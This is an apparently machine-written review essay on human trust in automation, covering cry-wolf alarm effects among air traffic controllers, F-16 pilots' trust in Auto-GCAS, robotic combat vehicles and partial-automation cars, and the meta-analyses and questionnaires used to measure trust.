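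About 47 per cent of the alerts to air traffic controllers were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones no less often and no more slowly, contrary to what the cry-wolf effect predicts. Their aircraft did not lose separation more often.

About 53 per cent of the alerts were true, compared with 56 per cent of those from the false-alarm-prone aid that slowed people's responses in the laboratory joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

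The controllers' other sources of information probably explain the difference. They often acted before the alert came. A controller who sees two tracks converging will turn one of the aircraft whether or not the alert works. Watching traffic is her main task, whereas checking the gauge distracted the students in the joystick experiment from theirs. She may also know why an alert is false. For example, if she has told a climbing pilot to level off below another aircraft, the software may predict a collision because it has no record of the instruction. That false alert gives her little reason to doubt the next one.

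The study therefore limits the cry-wolf finding to people who depend on the alarm for information. Wickens and colleagues did not measure trust, and controllers who ignored every alert and worked from the radar alone could have produced the same data. The facilities may also have differed in traffic and staffing. With only five facilities, a correlation between facility averages would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

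Estimates of the false-alert rate depend on the method. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of en route conflict alerts and 44 per cent of those nearer airports were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded. Their figures are useful for judging how many unnecessary alerts controllers receive, but not for testing the cry-wolf effect, because the method could count a true alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance.

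A conflict alert system in West Africa performed far worse. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of its 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. Controllers there had much more reason to ignore alerts, which made a cry-wolf effect more likely. But systems with this many false alerts produce few true ones to measure the effect with, and two are too few to show whether these controllers responded to true alerts more slowly.

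### A system that takes the controls

When the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) calculates that a fighter is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. A warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out or lost track of which way is up. The Air Force began using the system in its F-16 fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*), and pilots can switch it off.

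Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the developers' three design rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The developers ranked avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes because the system could not save anyone if pilots switched it off.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort, to establish when an automatic recovery would seem needless. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and the last point when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier work had used height instead of time. For example, a pilot with 300 metres to spare beyond what the pull-up requires has 1.5 seconds left to act when descending at 200 metres a second,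 but six seconds at 50 metres a second. A system that always took over with 300 metres to spare might therefore seem well timed in a steep dive but needless in a shallow one.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended above all on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, a recovery manoeuvre like the one they had learned in training, and a pair of arrows on the display that move together as an intervention approaches. The finding about false alarms agrees with laboratory evidence that they are particularly harmful. However, it is based on reasons pilots gave in interviews, and no group flew a version with frequent false alarms for comparison. One co-author, NASA's Mark Skoog, was also not neutral. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he speaks of a moral responsibility to win funding for such technology,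 which he says fighter pilots once resisted.

Ordinary F-16 pilots took longer to accept the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises surveys and interviews from three successive years of a study that ran from 2015 to 2018. The activation rate in the table is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

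| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it turned off. Then stories of saves spread. In the first, from Syria, the system was credited with keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground. Lyons describes the rescue of a student pilot, recorded on video, as the tipping point. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes what is probably the same incident, in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight and the system recovered the aircraft. By then the system had been credited with saving four pilots.

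If the activation rate means what it seems to, about two-thirds of pilots in the third year trusted the system highly although it had never taken over their aircraft. Their trust must have come from elsewhere, such as colleagues' stories, the video and their training. Pilots also used a related function, PARS, to trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves, so they could learn what it felt like without nearly crashing. Participants in an alarm experiment usually know only what the alarm has done in front of them, and the Beta model of trust is also based on a person's own experience.

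In the laboratory, errors usually change trust more than successes do, but in the Air Force a few saves seem to have outweighed the early errors. The saves were successes at the system's hardest task, so they may have worked like the simulated robot's successes with hard-to-reach objects, which restored trust when successes with easy-to-reach objects did not.

Needless interventions did not stop trust from growing either. Pilots in the second year were increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance, yet trust was higher in the third. Lyons notes that by then a fix was on its way and that pilots found the problem understandable and predictable and had some control over it. Like the controllers, they could attribute a false alarm to a known cause. That may be why the problem did less damage to trust than false alarms do in the laboratory. However, the slides do not give its frequency,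 and if it was rare, that alone could explain the difference.

During these three years, saves accumulated, instructors added the system to the curriculum, and engineers improved it after researchers passed on pilots' complaints. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and it is unclear from the slides whether the same people took part each year. The rise in trust is believable, but because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much of it the video caused.

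Very high trust in a system can still be poorly calibrated. The developers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened before, so it will not prevent them all. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expected a rescue, or use the system's arrows to judge how low they could go. Trust surveys cannot detect either habit, but comparing flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction might.

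### Taking over without losing trust

An Auto-GCAS intervention lasts seconds, whereas a pilot who supervises software for a whole flight has time to change her mind about it more than once. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. A pilot on board or at a ground station could take over at any time.

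Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from these flights. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue, which Wang and colleagues call the trust threshold. In their model, the pilot takes over when the threshold rises above her trust, which can happen even if her trust has not changed.

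The clearest example is taxiing, where the risk was low and the software worked as intended but accelerated and braked more gently than the pilots did. A test pilot sometimes became impatient and taxied by hand, while the engineers saw nothing wrong. Alarm researchers often take less use of an aid as a sign that its errors have reduced trust. Here the software made no error, and the pilot may have thought it perfectly safe.

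Take-off required more trust, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. A sudden downward pitch just after lift-off caused stress and distrust even if it was safe. During cruise, the software always held the aircraft's path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust grew slowly. Landing required the most trust. The pilots also preferred to do one kind of test themselves, in which the aircraft was rocked back and forth at increasing speed to measure its response. They accepted larger and faster movements from their own hands than from the software, although they knew the software had finer control.

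The slow growth in trust during a run of good performance matches what Lee and Moray found with automatic pumps. The changes between phases of flight also fit Chancey and Handley's proposal that trust matters most when people face a risk. But the flights test neither claim well. The five people rated trust afterwards, partly from signs such as hand positions and how often the pilot had disengaged the software, so those signs cannot also count as evidence that trust affects behaviour. The raters also knew how each flight had ended, and five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the flights to study trust, and they call for controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

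### Soldiers who drove the robot by hand

The armed robotic vehicles that a platoon tested at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 were less finished than the Canadian software, which outperformed its pilots in cruising flight. Soldiers controlled the vehicles from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) examines the results. Four crews, each with an operator and a gunner, trained in simulation and then on the vehicles before a live-fire exercise.

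Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology. The table gives their average agreement with statements about the robotic vehicle, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of acting autonomously | 1.43 | 2.00 |

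The crews still shot well enough to meet the Army's qualifying standard of 70 points out of 100 in 23 of 28 engagements, and four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew. Good scores from a person and a machine together may therefore be weak evidence that the person trusts the machine, because soldiers can also hit the target by doing the work themselves.

The soldiers had little trust in the autonomy and made little use of it, as alarm research would predict for an unreliable machine, and they did complain about reliability and safety. But Wiczorek and Meyer's students kept following a poor aid that they would have done better to ignore. The soldiers may have behaved differently because they were firing live ammunition and had another way to do the job. Brewer and colleagues did not compare manual and autonomous operation, so nobody knows whether the soldiers used the autonomy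 too little or were right to avoid it.

Soldiers may have driven by hand for reasons other than distrust. The vehicle's speed was limited in autonomous mode for safety, so a soldier in a hurry had reason to take over even if he trusted the software, like the impatient pilot on the taxiway. Faulty displays also made it harder to see what was happening, and the equipment was new to everyone. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and its averages are rough because there were so few soldiers and their ratings varied widely.

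The gunners' low rating for autonomy is odd because they never used the autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, distrust spread through the crew much as stories of saves spread trust among F-16 pilots. Distrust may therefore spread from person to person as well as from one machine to another, and a gunner who has never seen the machine fail has no experience of his own to correct that distrust.

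Training also seems to have had different effects in the two cases. F-16 pilots who practised the recovery manoeuvre felt it work, while soldiers who practised with unfinished vehicles probably encountered faults. Practice lets people find out what a machine can do, so it won't necessarily raise trust.

### A month with a car that steers

Car owners, unlike soldiers, mostly choose their own machines and decide when to use them. With partial automation, the car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lent 29 people a Volvo with such a system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Cameras recorded when drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or took both hands off the wheel.

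All three groups were distracted more often when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In two groups of ten, distraction became more common in the last two weeks. The third group, of nine, was often distracted from the start, and was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

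Over the weeks, the first two groups behaved as alarm research would predict. But Reagan and colleagues did not set the system's error rate, so they cannot say how much its reliability contributed to this behaviour. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly on easy stretches of motorway, where doing other things at the wheel feels safer anyway, some of the difference from manual driving would be due to the road.

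The third group's results are hard to interpret. The manuscript version, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), reports that this group drove after two software updates, one of which made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The researchers had recruited its members for their motorway mileage, and their training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had stressed its limits. Any of these differences could explain why the third group became distracted sooner, or its members may already have been more easily distracted.

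The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, another field experiment, reports that drivers may at first pay more attention with partial automation than without it. After six to eight weeks of practice, their workload with the system fell, at least on undemanding roads.

IIHS also describes a study of an alarm in a partly automated car. Fourteen people who were new to such systems drove a Tesla for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. When a sensor in the steering wheel did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the car gave louder and more urgent warnings, and eventually slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

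The drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Those warnings were false alarms in the sense that the drivers were already holding the wheel, yet drivers showed no cry-wolf effect and responded faster over time. The average warning became about half a second shorter after the first week, and by the fourth week the rate at which warnings escalated had fallen by 64 per cent.

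Responding to a reminder took only a nudge of the wheel, while ignoring one could lead to a lockout. With those incentives, people will answer an alarm even if they think it is wrong. Yet the drivers also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder, and the number of reminders per mile rose by 26 per cent. Compliance alone would have suggested that they were becoming more careful. However, the study did not vary the reminders, and with so few drivers, individual habits mattered a good deal. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

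Longer use may also change what people can do without the machine. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers, who had driven their current cars for 2.3 years on average. Several said they had lost skill or confidence at parking without sensors or cameras. One warned that a driver who is used to a parking alarm can get into trouble in a car that lacks one. The driver can easily take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is in the way, so reliance learned in one car can persist in another where it is dangerous. These are drivers' own accounts, and the study did not test their parking, but an hour-long alarm experiment could not have revealed the problem.

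### What an experiment would have to add

People who distrust a machine may stop using it, so surveys of its remaining users can overstate how much people trust it. Suppose 100 people try a lane-keeping system. Sixty rate their trust in it at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 6. If those 40 switch the system off for good and researchers later survey only its users, the average will rise to 8 even if nobody's trust has changed.

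Public surveys can have a similar problem if the group they report on changes over time. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* reports growing trust in assistive technology among drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. More cars came with the technology over those six years, so the drivers who met that condition may have changed. An experimenter can avoid this by letting participants switch an aid off, requiring those who do to take on the extra work, and continuing to ask all participants about their trust.

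Laboratory experiments could easily include reputation. Before a session with a collision-avoidance aid, half the participants could watch a video of the same aid preventing a crash. All participants would then see the same successes and failures during the session. If the video raised trust and the difference lasted through several false alarms, the result would support the pilots' account of how the student's rescue changed their minds. A video of a crash that the aid failed to prevent would test whether bad stories have more influence than good ones.

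Studying rare errors and long experience takes more time. At the pace of the joystick experiment, an aid that failed once in 1,000 trials would make one error about every eight hours. Researchers could spread the trials over several weeks on participants' own phones, or recruit hundreds of people and schedule a single failure for each at a different point. Neither design would show how people trust a system when they are in real danger. To study that, researchers still depend on people such as pilots and controllers, and could learn more from them by recording trust during the work instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

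## Meta-analyses and the measurement of trust

Many studies of robots and machine teammates involved only a few dozen people, so two studies can disagree by chance. Researchers reduce this problem with a meta-analysis. They search for all the studies on a question, keep those that meet set criteria, convert each result to a common unit called an effect size, and average these, usually giving larger studies more weight.

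For experiments, the effect size is often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If the average trust rating is 5 out of 7 for a reliable robot and 4 for an unreliable one, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. For studies that only record whether two things go together, the effect size is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. By convention, a d of 0.8 or an r of 0.4 is large, and a d of 0.2 or an r of 0.1 is small.

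### What matters for trust in robots

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten met their criteria for the analysis of correlations, and 11 for the analysis of experiments. They sorted the influences on trust into those of the robot, the person and the environment, which included the task and the team. They divided the robot's influence into performance, such as reliability and failure rate, and attributes, such as personality and how human it looks.

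The table gives the average effects on trust, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Factor | Correlation (r) | Experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |

Performance was most strongly linked to trust, which agrees with alarm research. But the experimental figure comes from only two studies, and one of them was Ross's simulated building search, in which the "robots" gave advice about video clips. Hancock and colleagues had excluded research on decision aids because robots, unlike decision aids, move and act, yet Ross's task was much like work with a decision aid. The agreement between robots and alarms is less impressive if half of the experimental evidence on robots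 comes from a task that resembles an alarm task.

The correlations for performance are also less certain than they look. Hancock and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.43, which seems to account for the number of participants but not for how much the results varied between the five studies. Chance differences between samples explain only about 3 per cent of that variation. A rough calculation that allows for the variation gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.9.

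The near-zero experimental effect of human characteristics is no more reliable, because it comes from only two studies, which found effects of 0.01 and −0.88. A simple average would be about −0.44, so nearly all the weight must have gone to the first study. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant.

An effect size also depends on how much the experimenter changed the machine. Suppose that every 20 percentage points of reliability add one point of trust for both an alarm and a robot, and that the standard deviation is again 1.5. An experimenter who compares an alarm at 90 and 70 per cent reliability will find a d of 0.67, while one who compares a robot at 90 and 50 per cent will find 1.33. The robot's errors would seem to matter twice as much, although people respond to both machines in the same way. Similarly, performance may rank above a robot's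 appearance partly because experimenters made larger changes to performance.

The analysis also does not show whether false alarms and misses affect trust in robots differently. Hancock and colleagues included "false alarm" among their search terms but report that evidence on false alarms from robots was limited. Their findings therefore match alarm research only in the direction of performance's overall effect on trust.

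Ten years later, Hancock and other colleagues extended the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They kept the three broad categories and identified several more factors that significantly influence trust. Every category now had significant influences, including the person, for which there had been little evidence in 2011. This suggests the earlier gap came from a shortage of studies. It doesn't show that the person matters as much as the robot's performance, because a statistically significant influence can still be weak.

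### Trust between people

If robots are becoming teammates, research on trust between people may be a better guide than research on alarms. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) combined 2,185 effect sizes from 338 studies of trust between people. They extended their theory to robots and other machines, but their data concern only people.

In the studies of people, perceived trustworthiness correlated at 0.34 with characteristics of the person being judged, 0.28 with the context and 0.27 with characteristics of the person judging. The corresponding 2011 figures for robots were 0.24, 0.11 and 0.09. Context and the person judging mattered more in the studies of people, though the robot figures come from far fewer studies.

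A person's reliability correlated with trust at 0.32, close to the 0.34 for robot performance. This similarity is weak evidence of a common mechanism, since different causes can have effects of similar size. Influences with no counterpart in an alarm task are more informative. Belonging to the same group correlated with perceived trustworthiness at 0.57, and sharing a mental model at 0.42. In the experiments, a person's reputation and the closeness of the relationship were the strongest predictors. Stories of saves by their collision-avoidance system seem to have had a similar effect on F-16 pilots' trust in it.

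An experimenter could test whether group membership also affects trust in machines by giving some participants a robot in their team's colours and others the same robot in a rival team's colours. If the two groups' trust differed even though the robot made identical errors, error rates would not fully explain trust.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but people can be vulnerable to a robot in ways they cannot be to an alarm. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), distinguish four situations. In the first, the only one typical of alarm experiments, a person depends on a robot without knowing how competent it is. In the others, a person shares personal information without knowing how the robot will use it, risks money in a game with the robot, or stands close to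 a large, heavy one.

McKenna and colleagues screened 5,309 records from 2011 to mid-2020. They placed eight of the selected studies in the first category and four or five in each of the others. Overall, the variables these studies examined increased trust. Studies of robots of uncertain competence were the most likely to show an increase, and McKenna and colleagues recommend that research on building trust focus on performance in such situations.

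This seems to confirm that performance matters, but the analysis does not establish that it matters more than the other categories. When McKenna and colleagues tested the differences between categories, the model was not significant. Only a model that treated each category separately was significant. Both results can hold at once. Suppose the average effect is 0.5 in one category (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.9) and 0.3 in another (−0.1 to 0.7). Only the first effect is distinguishable from zero, but the two effects are not distinguishable from each other.

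The categories also describe the situations in the studies, not what the experimenters varied. A fair test of vulnerability would use the same robot with the same error record, and vary only whether participants lose time, money or privacy when it makes a mistake.

### The missing comparison

Neither the 2011 analysis nor the one by McKenna and colleagues compares alarms with robots. The first excluded decision aids, and the second looked at human-robot interaction. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the 2011 work to all kinds of automation, using 164 experimental effect sizes from 30 studies. It presents the results as a foundation for future autonomous systems. This use assumes that findings transfer, because an average over robots and other automation would hide any difference between them.

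In 2011, Hancock and colleagues wrote that few if any studies had directly compared trust in robots with trust in other automation. Ullrich and colleagues cite research in which the two were strongly correlated, but they could be strongly correlated even if people trusted robots much less. If everyone rated robots exactly two points below alarms, the correlation would be perfect. Researchers also could not tell from the correlation whether a false alarm from a robot damages trust as much as one from a smoke detector.

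### What the questionnaires ask

A direct comparison would need a questionnaire that works equally well for both machines. For automation in general, researchers often use the 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People answer each item on a seven-point scale. Some items concern trust and others distrust, and researchers can combine them or score them separately.

Suppose one participant averages 6 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items, while another averages 4 and 3. If a researcher reverses the distrust scores and weights both sets equally, both participants score 4.5, although the first reported more trust and more distrust. If another researcher drops the distrust items to save time, the first participant's score rises to 6 even though her views haven't changed. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers how researchers use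 and alter this scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine the evidence that it measures what it should.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), Yamani, Long and colleagues compared Chancey's questionnaire on performance, process and purpose with another automation scale. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether a proposed grouping of questions fits the pattern of people's answers, and the multilevel version allows for several sets of answers from each person. The team found two distinct constructs, so a researcher who used one scale for an alarm and the other for a robot might be comparing two different attitudes.

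Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, examined whether people think the items in trust questionnaires apply to different kinds of robots. They describe a tension between wanting one standard measure for all robots and wanting to study social qualities such as benevolence. Comparing average ratings can mislead when a question makes more sense for one machine than for another. If half the people asked about a smoke detector's sincerity find the question meaningless and choose the midpoint, 4, while the rest choose 6, the average will be 5. A robot that everyone rates at 6 will seem more sincere, even though everyone who found the question meaningful gave both machines the same rating.

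Team scales raise the further question of how trust in a team relates to trust in its members, since the two may differ. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) addresses this question. In an invented example, someone rates her trust at 9 out of 10 for a human colleague, 9 for a drone and 5 for a ground robot, which averages about 7.7. But if the mission fails whenever any member fails, her trust in the team might reasonably be no higher than 5. A general automation scale measures trust in only one system, so it cannot show how her trust in the team depends on her trust in each member.

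*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses the concern that surveys designed to measure trust in people or in automation may not capture what is specific to human-autonomy teams. (A corrigendum appears in the same proceedings.) A sensitive measure is one whose scores change when trust changes. In an earlier comparison, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors*, two validated questionnaires and a single question were equally sensitive in a scenario about sorting Covid-19 patients. A single question may therefore be enough to detect a loss of trust, which supports using it after every trial, but it could not show whether the person had lost trust in the machine's ability or in its purpose.

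### Stated trust and behaviour

Questionnaires depend on people reporting their attitudes accurately. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, note that people may give the answer they think is socially desirable. Even an honest answer may predict behaviour poorly.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that, in the experiments Patton and Wickens examined that varied reliability, it affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

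Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with 72 and 56 students. Each student steered a simulated ship away from a collision while an aid recommended turning left or right. When a turn was necessary, the aid was correct 28 times out of 32 in the first experiment and 24 times out of 32 in the second. Students saw a score after each attempt and rated their trust once, at the end.

The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 among students who also saw how confident the aid was in its advice, and 0.67 among the rest. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low, but all three are large by the convention Hancock and colleagues used. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80 per cent of the variation in compliance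 unexplained, and even 0.67 leaves 55 per cent. Trust was a useful predictor by the standards of psychology, but a manager who knew only an operator's trust rating would often be wrong about what the operator did.

The first correlation is also imprecise. Pharmer and colleagues report that a correlation of 0.36 between trust and total score was not significant, though it would have been with 72 people. Unless this is a reporting error, the trust ratings probably came from only 20 to 30 students. With 25 people, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.7.

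The second experiment also tested whether people depend on an aid more when a problem is hard, and found that they depended on it less. Compliance fell from 81 per cent on easy problems to 73 per cent on moderate ones and 64 per cent on hard ones, while the aid's error rate rose from zero to 27 and then 41 per cent. Students recognised some of the bad advice, but they also followed correct advice less often on hard problems than on moderate ones. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the decline to lost trust, which is plausible, but students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show that it was lower on the hard problems.

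Trust can affect behaviour even when the correlation between them across people is low. Suppose Anna rates a good aid at 8 and a poor one at 6, while Ben rates them at 5 and 3. Both follow the good aid 90 per cent of the time and the poor one 60 per cent. For each person, trust and compliance are both lower with the poor aid. But a researcher who compares Anna and Ben on the good aid alone will find that their ratings differ by three points and their compliance is the same. Ben may just use the scale more cautiously. A study can separate differences within a person from differences between people only if it asks each person for repeated ratings.

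### Seventeen Army aviators

The students had a new task and little else to do, whereas pilots often do several jobs at once. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours, for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army technical report numbered for 2026. In four five-minute trials, the aviators monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped.

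Before the trials, the aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed Jian and colleagues' checklist. Those with a higher tendency gave higher ratings on the checklist, but neither measure significantly predicted how they used the automation. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability.

The task mattered much more. The aviators handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. A busy operator may use automation she doubts because doing the task badly herself would be worse.

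Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reported trust is insufficient to predict how aviators use automation. That is a sensible warning for a manager choosing whom to train, but the study does not show that trust and use are unrelated. By a rough calculation, comparing 17 people gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.63 or larger, so the study could easily have missed two of the three correlations that Pharmer and colleagues found. The checklist also gave only one rating for the automation after each trial, although the aviators made separate decisions about four tasks. An aviator who trusted the automation to track a target but not to handle the radio could not report that difference.

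The terms can mislead as well. Ranes and colleagues use "compliance" and "reliance" for different behaviour from that in alarm research.

| Term | Alarm research | Aviator study |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Acting as the system indicates when it gives a signal | Switching automation on after a prompt |
| Reliance | Acting as if all is well when the system is silent | Time with the automation switched on |

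An aviator who left the automation on for a whole trial while watching it constantly would score high on reliance in this study but low in an alarm experiment. The aviators' workload ratings did not fall as they used the automation more, and Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring it.

Eye movements could help distinguish these cases. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* examines how trust based on performance, process and purpose relates to where people look. Earlier observations by the same researchers suggested that people who trust automation more look at it less. However, people can also look at it for other reasons, such as preparing for the next alert.

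### Different measures for different machines

Researchers tend to choose measures that suit the machine they are studying. This is sensible within one study but makes studies hard to compare.

| Study | Machine | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancey and Handley | Signalling system | Performance, process and purpose | Response to signals and silence |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Ship navigation aid | One rating at the end | Turning as advised |
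| Ranes and colleagues | Automation for flight tasks | 12-item checklist after each trial | Handing over tasks |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Simulated robot with an arm | Rating after each shelf of objects | Interrupting the robot |
| Centeio Jorge and colleagues | Simulated robot teammate | Five-point scale | Time taken to answer calls for help |
| Fallahi and colleagues | Physical humanoid robot | Sincerity, reliability, capability and ethics | Doing what the robot asked |

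Suppose that a drop in reliability lowers trust ratings by 0.8 standard deviations and compliance by 0.4, for both an alarm and a robot. That two-to-one ratio is slightly smaller than the one in Patton and Wickens's review. If one laboratory measures compliance with the alarm and another measures trust in the robot, they will report effects of 0.4 and 0.8. A reader could easily conclude that people are twice as sensitive to a robot's errors, even though the difference comes entirely from what each laboratory measured.

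Comparing different measures can also hide a real difference between alarms and robots. A robot's errors might lower trust by 1.6 standard deviations and compliance by 0.8, while an alarm's errors lower them by 0.8 and 0.4. If one laboratory measured trust in the alarm and another measured compliance with the robot, both would report a drop of 0.8. The finding would seem to transfer in size as well as direction, even though the robot's errors had twice the effect on each measure.

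One laboratory could avoid both mistakes by giving the same people an alarm and a robot with the same error rates, recording trust ratings and compliance for each, and comparing the two machines on each measure separately. The researchers would also need to check that the questions group together in the same way for both machines, because otherwise identical wording might not measure the same attitude.
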